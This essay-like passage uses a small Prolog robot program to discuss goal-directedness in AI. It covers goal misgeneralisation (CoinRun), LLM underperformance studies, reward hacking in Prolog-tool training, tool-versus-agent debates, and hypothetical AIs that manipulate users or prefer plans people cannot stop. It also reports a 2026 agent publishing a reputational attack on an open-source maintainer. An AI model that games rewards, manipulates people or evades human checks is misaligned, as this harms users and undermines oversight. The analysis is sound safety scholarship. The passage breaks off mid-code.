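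Neither value ever reaches zero, so if every other move is worth nothing, a robot that always picks the highest value will keep going to the study for as long as we leave it running. If it has also learned that it can stay in the hall for a reward of 0.5, it makes three pointless trips and then stays in the hall on the fourth occasion, because the value of setting out for the study has fallen to 0.45. A robot that had also learned the garden route, with the same values of 1 and 0.9, would make six pointless trips, because it would have to learn separately for each route that the study was worthless.

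Dolan and Dayan call this kind of control model-free and call the stored numbers cached values. When the robot has to choose, it looks up a number instead of working out where each door leads. The number records past rewards but not what produced them. The Q-learner has no entry for the study that we could set to zero.

A model-based learner, by contrast, finds out where each move leads and what each room is worth, and works out a route's value when it needs it. If it discovers that the study is worth nothing, it takes this into account in its next choice. *Motivational control of habits* describes how neuroscientists match model-based control to the older psychological category of goal-directed action, and model-free control to that of habit.

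Long before anyone had worked out the mathematics of model-based learning, Edward Tolman and others ran experiments in which rats did something like it. Rats that had explored a maze without finding food there later learned the way to food faster than rats that had never seen the maze. They had apparently learned the layout before they had any use for it. The facts in the house program are similar, since the four `door` clauses are there before anyone asks for a route.

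Dolan and Dayan also describe an experiment by Simon and Daw in a maze much like our house, with rooms connected by one-way doors. People had to reach goals while the doors kept changing direction at random. A Q-learner would have done badly, since the value of a move could be out of date by the next step, and a model-based method did describe people's choices better than a model-free one. In other tasks, people seem to use both kinds of control. DYNA, a technique for machines, combines them by using experience from earlier trips to retrain the cached values. A robot with this ability could correct its values while it sat in the hall, and might never make the pointless trips.

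### Why the program that learns nothing passes

If we change the query to `path(hall,garden,P)`, the house program prints `[hall,garden]` immediately, with no practice and no trips to the study first. By the usual reading of the devaluation test, the program is therefore goal-directed even though it learns nothing, while the behaviour of the robot that was rewarded for reaching the study is habitual.

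This result is odd because the robot has a better claim to be pursuing something in other respects. Unlike the program, it actually goes to the study.

Part of the explanation is that a new query isn't really a devaluation. It gives the program a different goal, whereas Adams changed how his rats felt about the same food, and they changed what they did. The equivalent for the house program would be to keep the query and make the study worthless, say by flooding it. The program would still print the kitchen route, because it represents the study but doesn't record whether the study is worth reaching. The Q-learner does record worth, but it has no representation of the outcome that is worth having.

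We can give the program what it lacks by adding the fact `wanted(study)`. The query `wanted(Y), path(hall,Y,P)` then produces the route to the study. If we replace the fact with `wanted(garden)`, the same query produces the route to the garden. One extra line is enough to pass a stricter version of the test, so passing probably doesn't show very much about wanting.

The program still has trouble with the other criterion in *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, which is that an agent must show knowledge of what its own actions cause. As we saw in the previous section, the `door` clauses describe a walker's moves, not the program's own operations. A rat that stops pressing the lever has changed its own behaviour because of what that behaviour causes, whereas the program has changed a piece of advice.

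Psychologists designed the test for animals, which nobody doubts eat, act and prefer some things to others. They use it to find out whether a particular action depends on the present value of its outcome, not to establish that a system has preferences. For our two systems, the test shows where the goal is stored. The program keeps its goal in one place, where anyone can replace it. The effects of the Q-learner's goal are spread across the numbers stored for every move that ever led to the study, and we can change them only by more training or by editing the numbers one by one.

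### Running past the coin

A devaluation test assumes that the experimenter knows which outcome the animal has been working for, but with a trained agent, the experimenter may not know this.

The best-known demonstration is from 2022, when Lauro Langosco and colleagues published experiments with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level, jumping over obstacles as skilfully as before. The reward was specified correctly, since it had always been for the coin. But in training, going to the end of the level had also meant reaching the coin, and the agent had learned to go to the end instead of to the coin.

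Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralisation because the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels but the goal its designers had intended did not. Unlike the Q-learner, whose habit was a fixed response to each room, the CoinRun agent coped with levels it had never seen. If anything, it resembled the goal-directed rat, but with a goal that nobody had chosen. That goal might be described as "reach the end of the level", but "keep moving right" would predict most of the same behaviour, and only further tests could separate the two.

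More varied training reduced the problem. When the experimenters placed the coin at random in even a small percentage of the training levels, agents became much better at going for it. This remedy is easy to apply if one has already realised that the coin and the wall might not always be together, but it is difficult to think of every such pair in advance.

Later in 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind collected further examples, including one from a language model. They showed the model conversations in which the computer asked for the values of unknown quantities and then worked out a sum. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, it still asked a question before answering, such as what 6 was. It had apparently learned to always ask first, which fitted the examples it had seen as well as asking only when necessary did.

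In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues looked inside such an agent, a network that Langosco's team had trained to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found eleven channels in the network that represented the cheese's location, and by altering the activity in them, they could partly control where the mouse went. These channels are like the word `study` in our query in that a person can change them to redirect the behaviour. But finding them took a research project, the goal was stored in several places at once, and the cheese was only one of the things that the mouse was pursuing.

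Others have tried to prevent the problem during training. Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues argued in 2025 that training for the best average score allows goal misgeneralisation, because situations in which the two goals lead to different behaviour may be so rare that getting them wrong barely lowers the average. They proposed concentrating training on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. In their grid worlds, such methods were more robust than ordinary training, though not completely reliable.

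### How hard language models try

When users prompt a language model, they write down what they want and can read it again afterwards, as they can with a Prolog query. Unlike a query, though, a prompt doesn't determine how the system will go about the task, or whether it will perform as well as it can.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this. They define goal-directedness as a tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. The formal measures discussed earlier mostly reward success, so the mouse that found its cheese only 80% of the time got a low score. If 80% is the best its nose allows, Everitt and colleagues would give it full marks. Their formula compares what a system achieves with what it could have achieved:

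```
                         actual score − random score
goal-directedness  =  ---------------------------------
                       achievable score − random score
```

A system that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

One study of goal-directedness used a simulated table with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading is typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and with four blocks on the table, the tallest two average 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but averages only 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is its gain over random choice divided by the gain it could have achieved,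 which is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 0.67.

To estimate the achievable score, the researchers gave each model the parts of the task separately. They asked it only to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. A computer then simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder who made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. They treated the other tasks in a similar way:

| Task | What the model has to do |
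|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower from two of them |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, say how to divide all the blocks into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Given the heights, build the two towers, while 20% of its actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it |
| Combined | Build the two towers without being told the heights |

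They tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted every task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short when they had to measure the blocks themselves.

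The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got 9.65, 5.26, 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 cm. Three of these readings are higher than any block could be. The model wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block but would proceed for now, and then built a poor pair of towers.

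A Prolog system never does this. It searches for a proof of `door(hall,Z)` equally thoroughly whether that goal is the first of a thousand steps or the entire query.

Everitt and colleagues tested whether the models had lost track in a longer conversation. When they took the three Gemini models through the parts one after another in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length was not the full explanation. Encouragement helped a little. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it stayed well below what it could do.

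The ranking of the models was similar across the four tasks and roughly matched the ranking in a separate test, in which a tower of 15 blocks kept falling and the model could either rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement of blocks but no better than the others when they also had to plan it, so greater skill did not always come with greater goal-directedness.

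A low score can have more than one cause. The method assumes that a model understands how the parts fit together, but some models may not, since all of them needed a hint in the two-tower tasks that their first idea might not be the best. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring after one reading might therefore be pursuing a goal from training instead of the one in the prompt. The test measures only how far a model pursues the goal it was given, so it can't answer the question CoinRun raised about what else the model might be pursuing.

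Newer models have since replaced all eight. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, which have become much more common, but had to leave them out because these models kept inventing the table's responses instead of waiting for them. The results are therefore more useful as a guide to measuring goal-directedness than as evidence of how goal-directed current systems are.

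### Loosemore's argument about weak constraints

Richard Loosemore argues in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* that the best-known stories about AI disasters depend on an AI that reasons by rigid logic, and that a different kind of system would not behave as they describe. This is nearly the opposite of the view that goals written in logic are safer because we can read them.

One of these stories, which Loosemore calls the Maverick Nanny, concerns a superintelligent AI programmed to make people happy. It puts everyone on a dopamine drip despite their protests. Loosemore says that people who find this plausible have in mind a design he calls Canonical Logical AI. Its basic elements each stand for something definite in the world, and logical rules combine them into statements. The system has explicit goals, which it breaks into subgoals. This design is close to Kowalski's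 fox with a utility function added, and Loosemore traces its goal mechanism to Newell and Simon.

Loosemore objects that such an AI would contradict itself. A machine clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its concepts are imprecise, its information can be out of date, and it sometimes has to cut a search short at an arbitrary point. It would therefore know that its conclusions can be wrong. When its programmers told it that the dopamine plan was plainly the result of an error, it could go ahead only by treating its conclusion as beyond question, which Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argues that a machine that could ignore such a glaring inconsistency would have ignored others throughout its development, and would never have become intelligent enough to threaten anyone.

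Loosemore also thinks the problem would be easy to fix, because designers could include code that makes the AI consult them before it acts. Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI might get round such a requirement by rewiring the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why the AI wouldn't have to consult them about the rewiring first. He thinks Yudkowsky had tacitly assumed that efficiency comes before everything else, when a designer could just as well rank it near the bottom.

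Loosemore proposes an alternative he calls swarm relaxation, in which a huge number of simple elements, linked by weak constraints, keep changing until they satisfy as many of the constraints as possible. For a household robot, the constraints might include getting to the study quickly, keeping the carpets clean, not waking anyone and not doing things that people object to. No single constraint determines what the robot does, so a mistake in one should do little harm. Loosemore points to about seven billion human beings as working examples of such systems, whereas there are no examples of human-level logical AI. This is fair evidence that such systems can be intelligent, but weaker evidence that they are safe.

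Commenters on Loosemore's essay mostly reject the idea that the AI in these stories thinks it is infallible. One supposes that the designers meant to write a rule for benevolence but wrote a rule for something else, B001. A superintelligent AI might fully understand that B001 isn't what people mean by benevolence, but it was built to increase B001, and the commenter asks why it would change itself to pursue anything else. Another commenter, in the discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, says that the AI would listen to the protests and update its beliefs about what people want, but that this would make little difference to its actions because its goal was never to do what people want. A third suggests that "value infallibility" would be a better name for what Loosemore describes.

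Suppose a user asks the house program for a route to the study but means the garden. Adding the fact `meant(garden)` would have no more effect than adding `goal(study)` did in the previous section, because the program's procedure has no step for checking whether the query is right.

Loosemore answered that carrying on regardless was exactly what he meant by the doctrine. When a commenter distinguished doing something foolish while believing it is right from doing it while knowing it is foolish, Loosemore said he meant the second. This seems to me to abandon the contradiction central to his essay, because someone who knows that her employer would disapprove of what she is doing, and does it anyway, need not hold inconsistent beliefs.

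His second argument still stands. He agreed that certain planning mechanisms would produce the behaviour in the stories, but thought they would produce it all the time, making an AI built on them too incompetent to be dangerous. The CoinRun agent is some evidence against this, since it was competent at everything except going to the right place. But it was a small network playing a simple game, and it did not detect that it was making a mistake, so we can't learn much from it about a machine that does.

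Some commenters partly agreed with Loosemore. One argued that whether an AI protects its goals from revision depends on how it is built, and that Loosemore's critics were treating one design as if it were the only one. The usual answer was that every program executes its code, so whatever process decides when to revise a goal is the real goal. The commenter replied that if a paperclip-making machine crashes, we don't say that crashing was its goal, even though it crashed by executing its code. The reply seems right, for much the same reason that we rejected utility functions that fit any behaviour.

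Trained networks resemble Loosemore's proposal more than the logical design he attacked, at least in having no list of explicit goals and in spreading their knowledge over many small elements. They don't match his proposal exactly, since he wrote in his essay that nobody had yet built a complete swarm relaxation system. Still, the agents that took unsanctioned actions in 2026 ran on networks of this kind, so abandoning rigid logic has not been enough to prevent such actions.

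His claim that many weak constraints will correct each other also depends on their errors being independent. Suppose five constraints each have a 10% chance of being wrong and the majority decides. If the errors are independent, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If they all have the same cause, it will be wrong 10% of the time, and adding more constraints won't help. Training can easily produce errors with a common cause. In CoinRun, every level the agent saw had the coin at the right-hand end, so it would have learned the same thing about where to go from every level.

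## When a system that answers questions becomes an agent

Much writing about AI risk assumes that any very intelligent system would pursue goals. Shah's post *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019) argues that such a system need not pursue goals, although economic pressure makes it likely that it will. A commenter on the post gave logic-based reasoners as the standard example of AI without goal-directed behaviour, since they only try to prove or disprove a statement from a database.

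Shah agreed, but said it wasn't clear how anyone would use such a reasoner to act in the world. If they asked it which action would lead to the highest value of some function, and then took that action, the resulting behaviour would be goal-directed. The commenter replied that people could use these systems as oracles, which only answer questions, while humans do the asking and acting.

### Making the house program act

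We can make the change that Shah describes in a few lines. Suppose that Prolog controls a robot standing in the hall. We keep the six original clauses and add the following, with the first line at the top of the file:

```
:- dynamic at/1, door/2.
at(hall).

score(Room,S) :- path(Room,study,P), length(P,N), S is -N.

best(Here,Room) :- door(Here,Room), score(Room,S),
                   \+ ( door(Here,Other), score(Other,T), T > S ).

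act :- at(Here), best(Here,Room),
       (  drive(Room) -> retract(at(Here)), assertz(at(Room))
       ;  retract(door(Here,Room))  ).

run :- ( act -> run ; true ).
```

The first line lets the facts about doors and the robot's position change while the program runs. `score` counts the rooms on a route to the study and makes the count negative, so the study scores −1 and the kitchen and garden each score −2. `best` picks the neighbouring room with the highest score. `\+` succeeds when Prolog fails to prove what follows, here that some other room scores higher.

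`act` finds the best room and calls `drive` to move the robot there. `drive` stands for whatever command operates the wheels, and it succeeds only if the robot gets through the door. The program updates the robot's position if `drive` succeeds and deletes the fact about that door if it fails. `run` repeats `act` until `best` has no answer, which happens in the study because no door leads out of it.

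The query `best(hall,Room)` gives the kitchen, which ties with the garden but comes first in the file. If we added `door(hall,study)` as the last of the door facts, the answer would be the study. Unlike the original house program, this one compares where its options lead.

Now suppose that someone has locked the door between the hall and the kitchen:

| Query | What happens |
|---|---|
| `best(hall,Room)` | Prolog prints `kitchen`, and the robot stays where it is. |
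| `act` | The robot tries the kitchen door, the program deletes the fact about it, and the robot stays in the hall. |
| `run` | The robot tries the kitchen door, then goes through the garden to the study. |

Only the last of these is goal-directed behaviour, but it is hard to say which line contains the goal. The word `study` occurs in `score`, which by itself only helps to answer questions. The word does not occur in `act` or `run`, and if we replaced it with `garden` in `score`, they would take the robot to the garden instead.

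If a goal is a working part of a system, the program most plausibly becomes an agent when we add `act`, which turns the `door` facts into a model of moves that the system itself can make. But a single call to `act` stops at the first locked door, so we also need `run`, a crude version of Kowalski's agent cycle. If a goal is whatever helps us predict a system, there is no sharp line between answering questions and being an agent. Assuming that the program seeks the study already helps us predict what `best` will print, and once we add `run`, it also lets us predict where the robot will end up.

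A person could replace `act` and `run` by reading the answer, trying the door, correcting the facts if it was locked, and asking again. She would take the same route as the robot, but the goal of reaching the study would be hers. The commenter had this arrangement in mind.

### Queries with side effects

Even without a robot, Prolog can do more than prove statements. The query

```
?- retract(door(hall,kitchen)), path(hall,study,P).
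```

deletes the fact about the kitchen door and then prints the garden route. If we swap the two halves, Prolog prints the kitchen route first and deletes the fact afterwards. The order matters because `retract` is an instruction in the form of a statement. The deletion is also permanent, since backtracking doesn't put the fact back.

Many Prolog systems can also run operating system commands. On a Unix machine, the query `shell('rm notes.txt')` deletes the file `notes.txt`, and Prolog then reports `true`. The query is a Prolog goal like any other, except that the system proves it by running the command. Whether a Prolog program only answers questions therefore depends on which commands it can call.

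Side effects alone don't give a program a goal, however. The robot's program chooses between doors because of where they lead, but a program that adds each query to a log changes a file every time someone uses it, regardless of what the log will achieve.

### Karnofsky's tools

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI, for neglecting the difference between systems like `best` and systems like `run`. In the extract *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he calls the first kind tools and the second kind agents. Both work out which action would maximise some quantity, but a tool reports the action in a form people can use, while an agent carries it out.

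Karnofsky's main example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who doesn't like the route can ignore it or change the settings, and nothing in the program's design would lead it to trick her into taking it. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software worked like this or easily could, because programmers can separate the calculation from what happens to the result. He concluded that tools should be "our default picture" of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and that it was a "category error" to describe such a program as wanting something.

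Karnofsky's charge of a category error, a mistake like asking what colour Tuesday is, seems too strong. His tool and his agent share their first step. If it makes no sense to say that the tool wants something, any wanting in the agent must come from the instruction to carry out the result, but that instruction carries out whatever result it receives. It seems better to say that a tool lacks the agent's connection between calculation and action. "Google Maps wants me to take the motorway" is then false, but we can understand it and explain why it is false.

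The idea goes back to Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a record of a phone call and emails between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype. Karnofsky sketched a two-line program that predicts the result of a hypothetical action and prints it. Tallinn thought such a system would be unstable, because someone could connect it to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it about what to do. His example was a master program that repeatedly queried it about which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

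In our program, `run` has the role of the master, and it is one line long. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless they connect the car to it, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He was more worried that someone would use a powerful tool to take over the world.

### Advice and manipulation

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky that reporting a plan is much harder than it sounds. The full explanation for a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue would be a tree of billions of positions. A useful tool would have to select which information to show its users, and its programmers would have to define what makes a selection good.

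Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks a question-answering system how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The system tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself. His death gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction correct.

This worry applies to systems that choose their answers by the effect those answers will have on people. `best` isn't one of them, because it ranks rooms by where they lead, and no clause in the program describes what a user will do after reading the answer. A commenter on Shah's post suggested building powerful oracles in the same way, so that they run for a fixed number of steps and give their best guess without modelling the consequences of giving it. Such an oracle could be wrong, but it couldn't set out to deceive anyone. The commenter admitted that nobody yet knew how to build one.

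In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) similarly distinguishes advice that would work well if people followed it from advice designed to get people to follow it. He accepts that competition may still favour systems whose messages appeal for the wrong reasons.

Drexler also proposes picturing advanced AI as a large collection of services that each perform a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a component. Some would develop new services. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and progress wouldn't depend on them. In Shah's example, one service makes one-hour plans, and another carries out the next step of a plan and leaves instructions for the step after that.

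However, parts that each do one limited task can be combined into a program that keeps acting. `best` stops after answering one question and `act` stops after attempting one move, but `run` combines them into a program that takes the robot all the way to the study. Drexler writes in his report that the conditions for avoiding such emergent agent-like behaviour need more research.

### Why people turn tools into agents

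Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that AI tools won't remain tools for long because people want results more than advice. Someone who asks Google Maps for directions wants to be at her destination, preferably without driving.

People are also slow. Suppose the robot's program takes one second to choose a room and its owner takes nine seconds to read and approve the choice. Even an infinitely fast program would save only a tenth of the time, whereas removing the owner would make the process ten times as fast. As the program improves, the owner holds it back more. Gwern describes how this happened in chess played by people with the help of programs. At first the humans improved the programs' play by choosing among their suggestions, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

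Gwern also argues that agents will be better even at answering questions, because they can choose which data to look at, what to look up and how long to spend on a problem. If acting doesn't help, an agent can learn to only answer, so with enough training it should never do worse than a tool.

Yudkowsky had similarly argued that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. Prolog is a partial counterexample, since it answers questions by searching in a fixed order, without deciding how to think. But that fixed order also causes the house program's endless loop.

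In the discussion of his post, Shah took the economic argument seriously but pointed out that some chance of causing a catastrophe makes a system less efficient. He hoped developers would see this, though he acknowledged that they might underestimate the danger or feel they were in a race.

### How Karnofsky's prediction turned out

Karnofsky's prediction seemed correct at first. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, answered questions, and people decided what to do with the answers. He was also right that the calculation can be separated from its use. A language model produces text, and its developers can display the text or pass it to software that treats it as commands. But this separation also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent. In 2025 and 2026, the large AI companies were selling agents that write code, run it, read the results and decide what to do next.

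His claim that connecting a tool to a master is neither easy nor tempting has held up worst. The Model Context Protocol is now a standard for such connections. Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *PrologMCP*, explain that once a developer has made software available through it, any compatible agent can use that software. Some people also build agents for fun. Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *An AI Called Winter*, describes a bot on the social network Bluesky that sets its own aims and runs programs it has written. Quinn Wilton, who set it up, called it "a small weekend project".

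Karnofsky was writing about AGI, and he might say that language models fall short of it. But he thought a programmer who sought power by letting an AGI act would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety. Companies and hobbyists have let language models act for much more ordinary reasons, such as saving time.

None of this refutes his claim that tools are safer. In February 2026 an agent published an attack on the reputation of a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used graphing library. Lemmer-Webber reports that her friends disagree about whether the agent wrote it unprompted, but either way, a tool would only have shown its user a draft.

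### Language models that call Prolog

Karnofsky expected a tool to give its users a clear view of its reasoning. Language models often write out their reasoning, but *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2025) cites growing evidence that this text doesn't always match how the model reached its answer. One response is to have the model write a Prolog program and let Prolog do the reasoning, since anyone can check a Prolog proof.

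Mensfelt and colleagues tested this on puzzles that consist of facts and rules about people and animals, followed by a yes-or-no question. The language model translated each puzzle into a Prolog program and a query, and Prolog worked out the answer:

| | 400 puzzles of all kinds | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Prolog | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning at length | 100% | 95% |
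| Claude Sonnet 4.6, answering directly | 98.8% | |
| GPT-4.1 with Prolog | 100% | 99% |
| o4-mini, reasoning at length | 99.8% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1, answering directly | 76.2% | |

The harder puzzles were ones in which an unusual treatment of "not" affects the answer.

These combinations contain a Prolog goal in the literal sense, but the model writes it to answer someone else's question, and the goal disappears when the session ends. Suppose we ask for a route in the version of the house that sends Prolog into a loop. The server that Mensfelt and colleagues built limits the depth of each search, so it would report that the query had reached the limit. The language model could then change the order of the doors and try again. The combination can therefore change its method when the first one fails, and it is the model that makes the change.

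In the experiment, some of the persistence came from an ordinary program separate from the model and Prolog. It sent error messages back to the model and allowed up to five attempts, but only if the Prolog code was missing, wouldn't load or failed to run. A Prolog program that ran without errors but gave a wrong answer would be accepted.

The Prolog code doesn't necessarily show what the whole system is doing. Mellgren and colleagues trained a small language model to solve school maths problems with Prolog. When they rewarded it mainly for right answers and correct formatting, the most accurate version got about 90% right, but fewer than 2% of its programs passed a basic check for structure. The model reasoned in English and used Prolog only for the final calculation. For example, if three boxes hold twelve eggs each and five eggs break, such a model might work out 36 in English and give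 Prolog only 36 − 5.

Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. They had wanted the model to reason in Prolog, but these rewards didn't require it to. They conclude that there is a trade-off between accuracy and programs that people can check, but their results suggest it can be small. When they told the model to review its reasoning before writing code and allowed up to 20 attempts per problem, adding rewards for structure raised the share of programs that passed the check from 1% to 91% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The check was loose, so much of the reasoning behind some of these programs may still have been done in English.

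### Winter's rules for itself

Winter, the bot that Wilton set up, uses logic programs to regulate its own behaviour. It writes them in Datalog, a simpler relative of Prolog. Early on, it posted so much that it set off automatic moderation. It then wrote rules to check whether it was posting too often, and it now apparently runs them before every post. A rule against making more than four replies in one conversation might look like this:

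```
too_many(Thread) :- replies(Thread,N), N > 4.
```

Lemmer-Webber wondered whether the rules made any difference, and compared Winter to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of the people around him. Wilton has confirmed that the programs run, but the language model could still post what it would have posted without their results.

Lemmer-Webber put the question to Winter, which replied in a blog post. Winter called a query a "ritual" if it would have done the same thing without it, and concluded that some of its queries were rituals and others were not. In one case, a query showed that it had made three of the four replies it was allowed, but it still reconsidered whether to reply again.

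A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, for the reason Mellgren and colleagues give. Wilton could learn more by making the query return a false count and watching whether Winter posted more or less. If Winter's posting didn't change, the rule would have no effect, like the fact `goal(study)` in the house program.

Even if the rule affects Winter's behaviour, it constrains Winter less than `best` constrains the robot. `act` can't move the robot without calling `best`, but Winter's language model wrote the rule and could rewrite it. To make the limit binding, Wilton could have the software that sends the posts run the query and block any post over the limit.

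Winter's longer-term aims depend on its records in a similar way. The model remembers nothing from one session to the next, so the bot writes its thoughts and aims to a public database and rereads them when it starts. If Wilton emptied the database, the model would start without those aims, but a new model might take them up if she kept the database. The records specify the aims, as the word `study` in `score` specifies where the robot should go, but they have no effect until a model reads and acts on them.

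## Whether harmful actions are as available as harmless ones

The robot in the previous section can only drive from one room to another. It can't break down a locked door, because no clause in its program describes breaking one. Stories about dangerous AI usually involve a system with far more freedom. For example, someone asks it to rid the world of disease, and it compares curing everyone with killing everyone, then kills them because that is easier. Critics object that the two options look alike only because the story describes each in a few words. In an actual program, each would need its own model of the world, its own definitions and its own code.

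If the critics are right, giving a system a goal doesn't give it harmful ways of pursuing that goal, and somebody would have to supply those too.

### Near and far mode

Part of the objection is psychological. According to construal level theory, which Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman began to develop in the 1990s, people think about distant things in more abstract terms than near ones. Things can be distant in time or space, but also socially, as strangers are, or because they are unlikely. In one questionnaire, people choose whether "locking a door" is better described as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". Liberman and Trope found that people preferred the more abstract descriptions more often for things they imagined doing next year than for things they imagined doing tomorrow.

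Distance also seems to affect what people take into account. Students cared more about an assignment's difficulty when choosing one for the near future, and more about whether the topic was interesting when choosing one for later. However, in 2022 Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the published studies of such effects, allowing for journals' tendency to print positive results, and concluded that they had been greatly overestimated.

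Robin Hanson calls the two kinds of thinking near mode and far mode. In his account, near mode guides what people do, while far mode is largely for making a good impression. In November 2008, during a public debate with Yudkowsky about AI, Hanson warned that people who think about the distant future tend to be too confident, rely on theories and loose abstractions, and neglect details and feasibility. "Kill everyone" is a good example of a far-mode description. Like "securing the house", which leaves out the key, it names a result without any of the steps towards it.

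The LessWrong post *A speculation on Near and Far Modes* suggests that most adults use far mode only casually and never reason about its contents, but that children have to rely on it because they lack the practical knowledge that near mode needs. Anyone who thought about superintelligent machines in 2012 had to rely on far mode for much the same reason.

By 2024 it had become easier to think concretely about AI risk. In *Near-mode thinking on AI*, Järviniemi (2024) contrasts rehearsing the classic arguments about AI risk with designing the exact tests that would show whether a new model was capable enough to worry about. Working on such tests had changed how he thought about the arguments. One reader replied in the comments that this was "Too near!", because the larger risks would come from later systems with abilities that the current ones lacked.

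### Armstrong's list

In *Tools versus agents*, a response to Karnofsky's case for tools, Armstrong (2012) gives an example of the kind of list that critics object to. He imagines asking a superintelligent AI, which has no objectives except the ones we give it, to prevent human suffering. It comes up with two plans, one to kill all humans and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out the first plan, whereas a tool would show us both and let us pick the second.

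Armstrong adds that the tool's real list of plans would be much longer. It would have separate entries for killing everyone with engineered plagues, nuclear weapons and nanobots, followed by several ways of lobotomising everyone. The good plans might not appear on it at all.

Some commenters thought this had little to do with software. One accused Armstrong of assuming an opaque AI, ascribing intentions to it and generalising from fiction. He offered the spam filter as a real system that outperforms people at its task, and pointed out that programmers know how and why it works. Another told a defender of the post to look at what happens when an existing tool gets more computing power. The house program illustrates his point, since on a computer a million times faster it would print the same routes sooner.

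Both were complaining about the same habit, though neither used the phrase "far mode". To make "cure all diseases" an option, a programmer would have to represent diseases, bodies and treatments, and define when somebody counts as cured. Adding "kill all humans with nanobots" would mean representing nanobots, which nobody knows how to build. Listing the two phrases together hides the difference in how much work they would take to program.

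But harmful and harmless actions also have a lot in common. A system that chooses doses of a drug has to predict what each dose will do to the patient, and a model that is accurate over the whole range will predict which doses are fatal. The programmer therefore doesn't need a second model for poisoning, and would have to do extra work to make the system unable to represent it.

Armstrong knew that his entries were abbreviations. He writes that the most efficient action won't be "kill all humans" but something like implementing an algorithm, funding a research laboratory and emailing a politician, or just typing a sequence of commands. At that level, harmful and harmless plans consist of the same kinds of steps. Armstrong thinks the hard part is getting an accurate summary of where the commands lead, since a plan to kill everyone could appear on the list as a plan to cure everyone.

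He also describes a harmful plan that would drop off the list, one that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. If people have to carry out the plan themselves, they will become suspicious after one or two deaths and stop, so the plan won't achieve anything. The AI would therefore favour plans that people don't want to stop or can't stop. One commenter was more hopeful, suggesting that having to win people's acceptance might make the plans more reasonable.

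No system could check every plan. With ten possible commands at each step, there are 10²⁰ twenty-step plans, and checking a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years. A reader's summary of Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), which Yudkowsky endorsed, makes the general point that an AI would need rules of thumb to find promising plans. Those rules determine which plans are available in practice.

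The same summary also applies the complaint about abstraction to the other side. "Answer questions safely" is as much a far-mode description as "kill everyone". It is easy to say that a tool will just report its plans, but much harder to specify such a tool formally and prove that it will do so.

### A planner outside a locked study

A small planner can illustrate the dispute. A robot is in the hall, the study is locked, and the key hangs on a hook in the hall. In the program below, `s(hall,no_key,locked)` describes a situation in which the robot is in the hall without the key and the study door is locked. Each `step` clause gives an action and the situations before and after it.

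```
step(fetch_key,  s(hall,no_key,Door), s(hall,key,Door)).
step(unlock,     s(hall,key,locked),  s(hall,key,open)).
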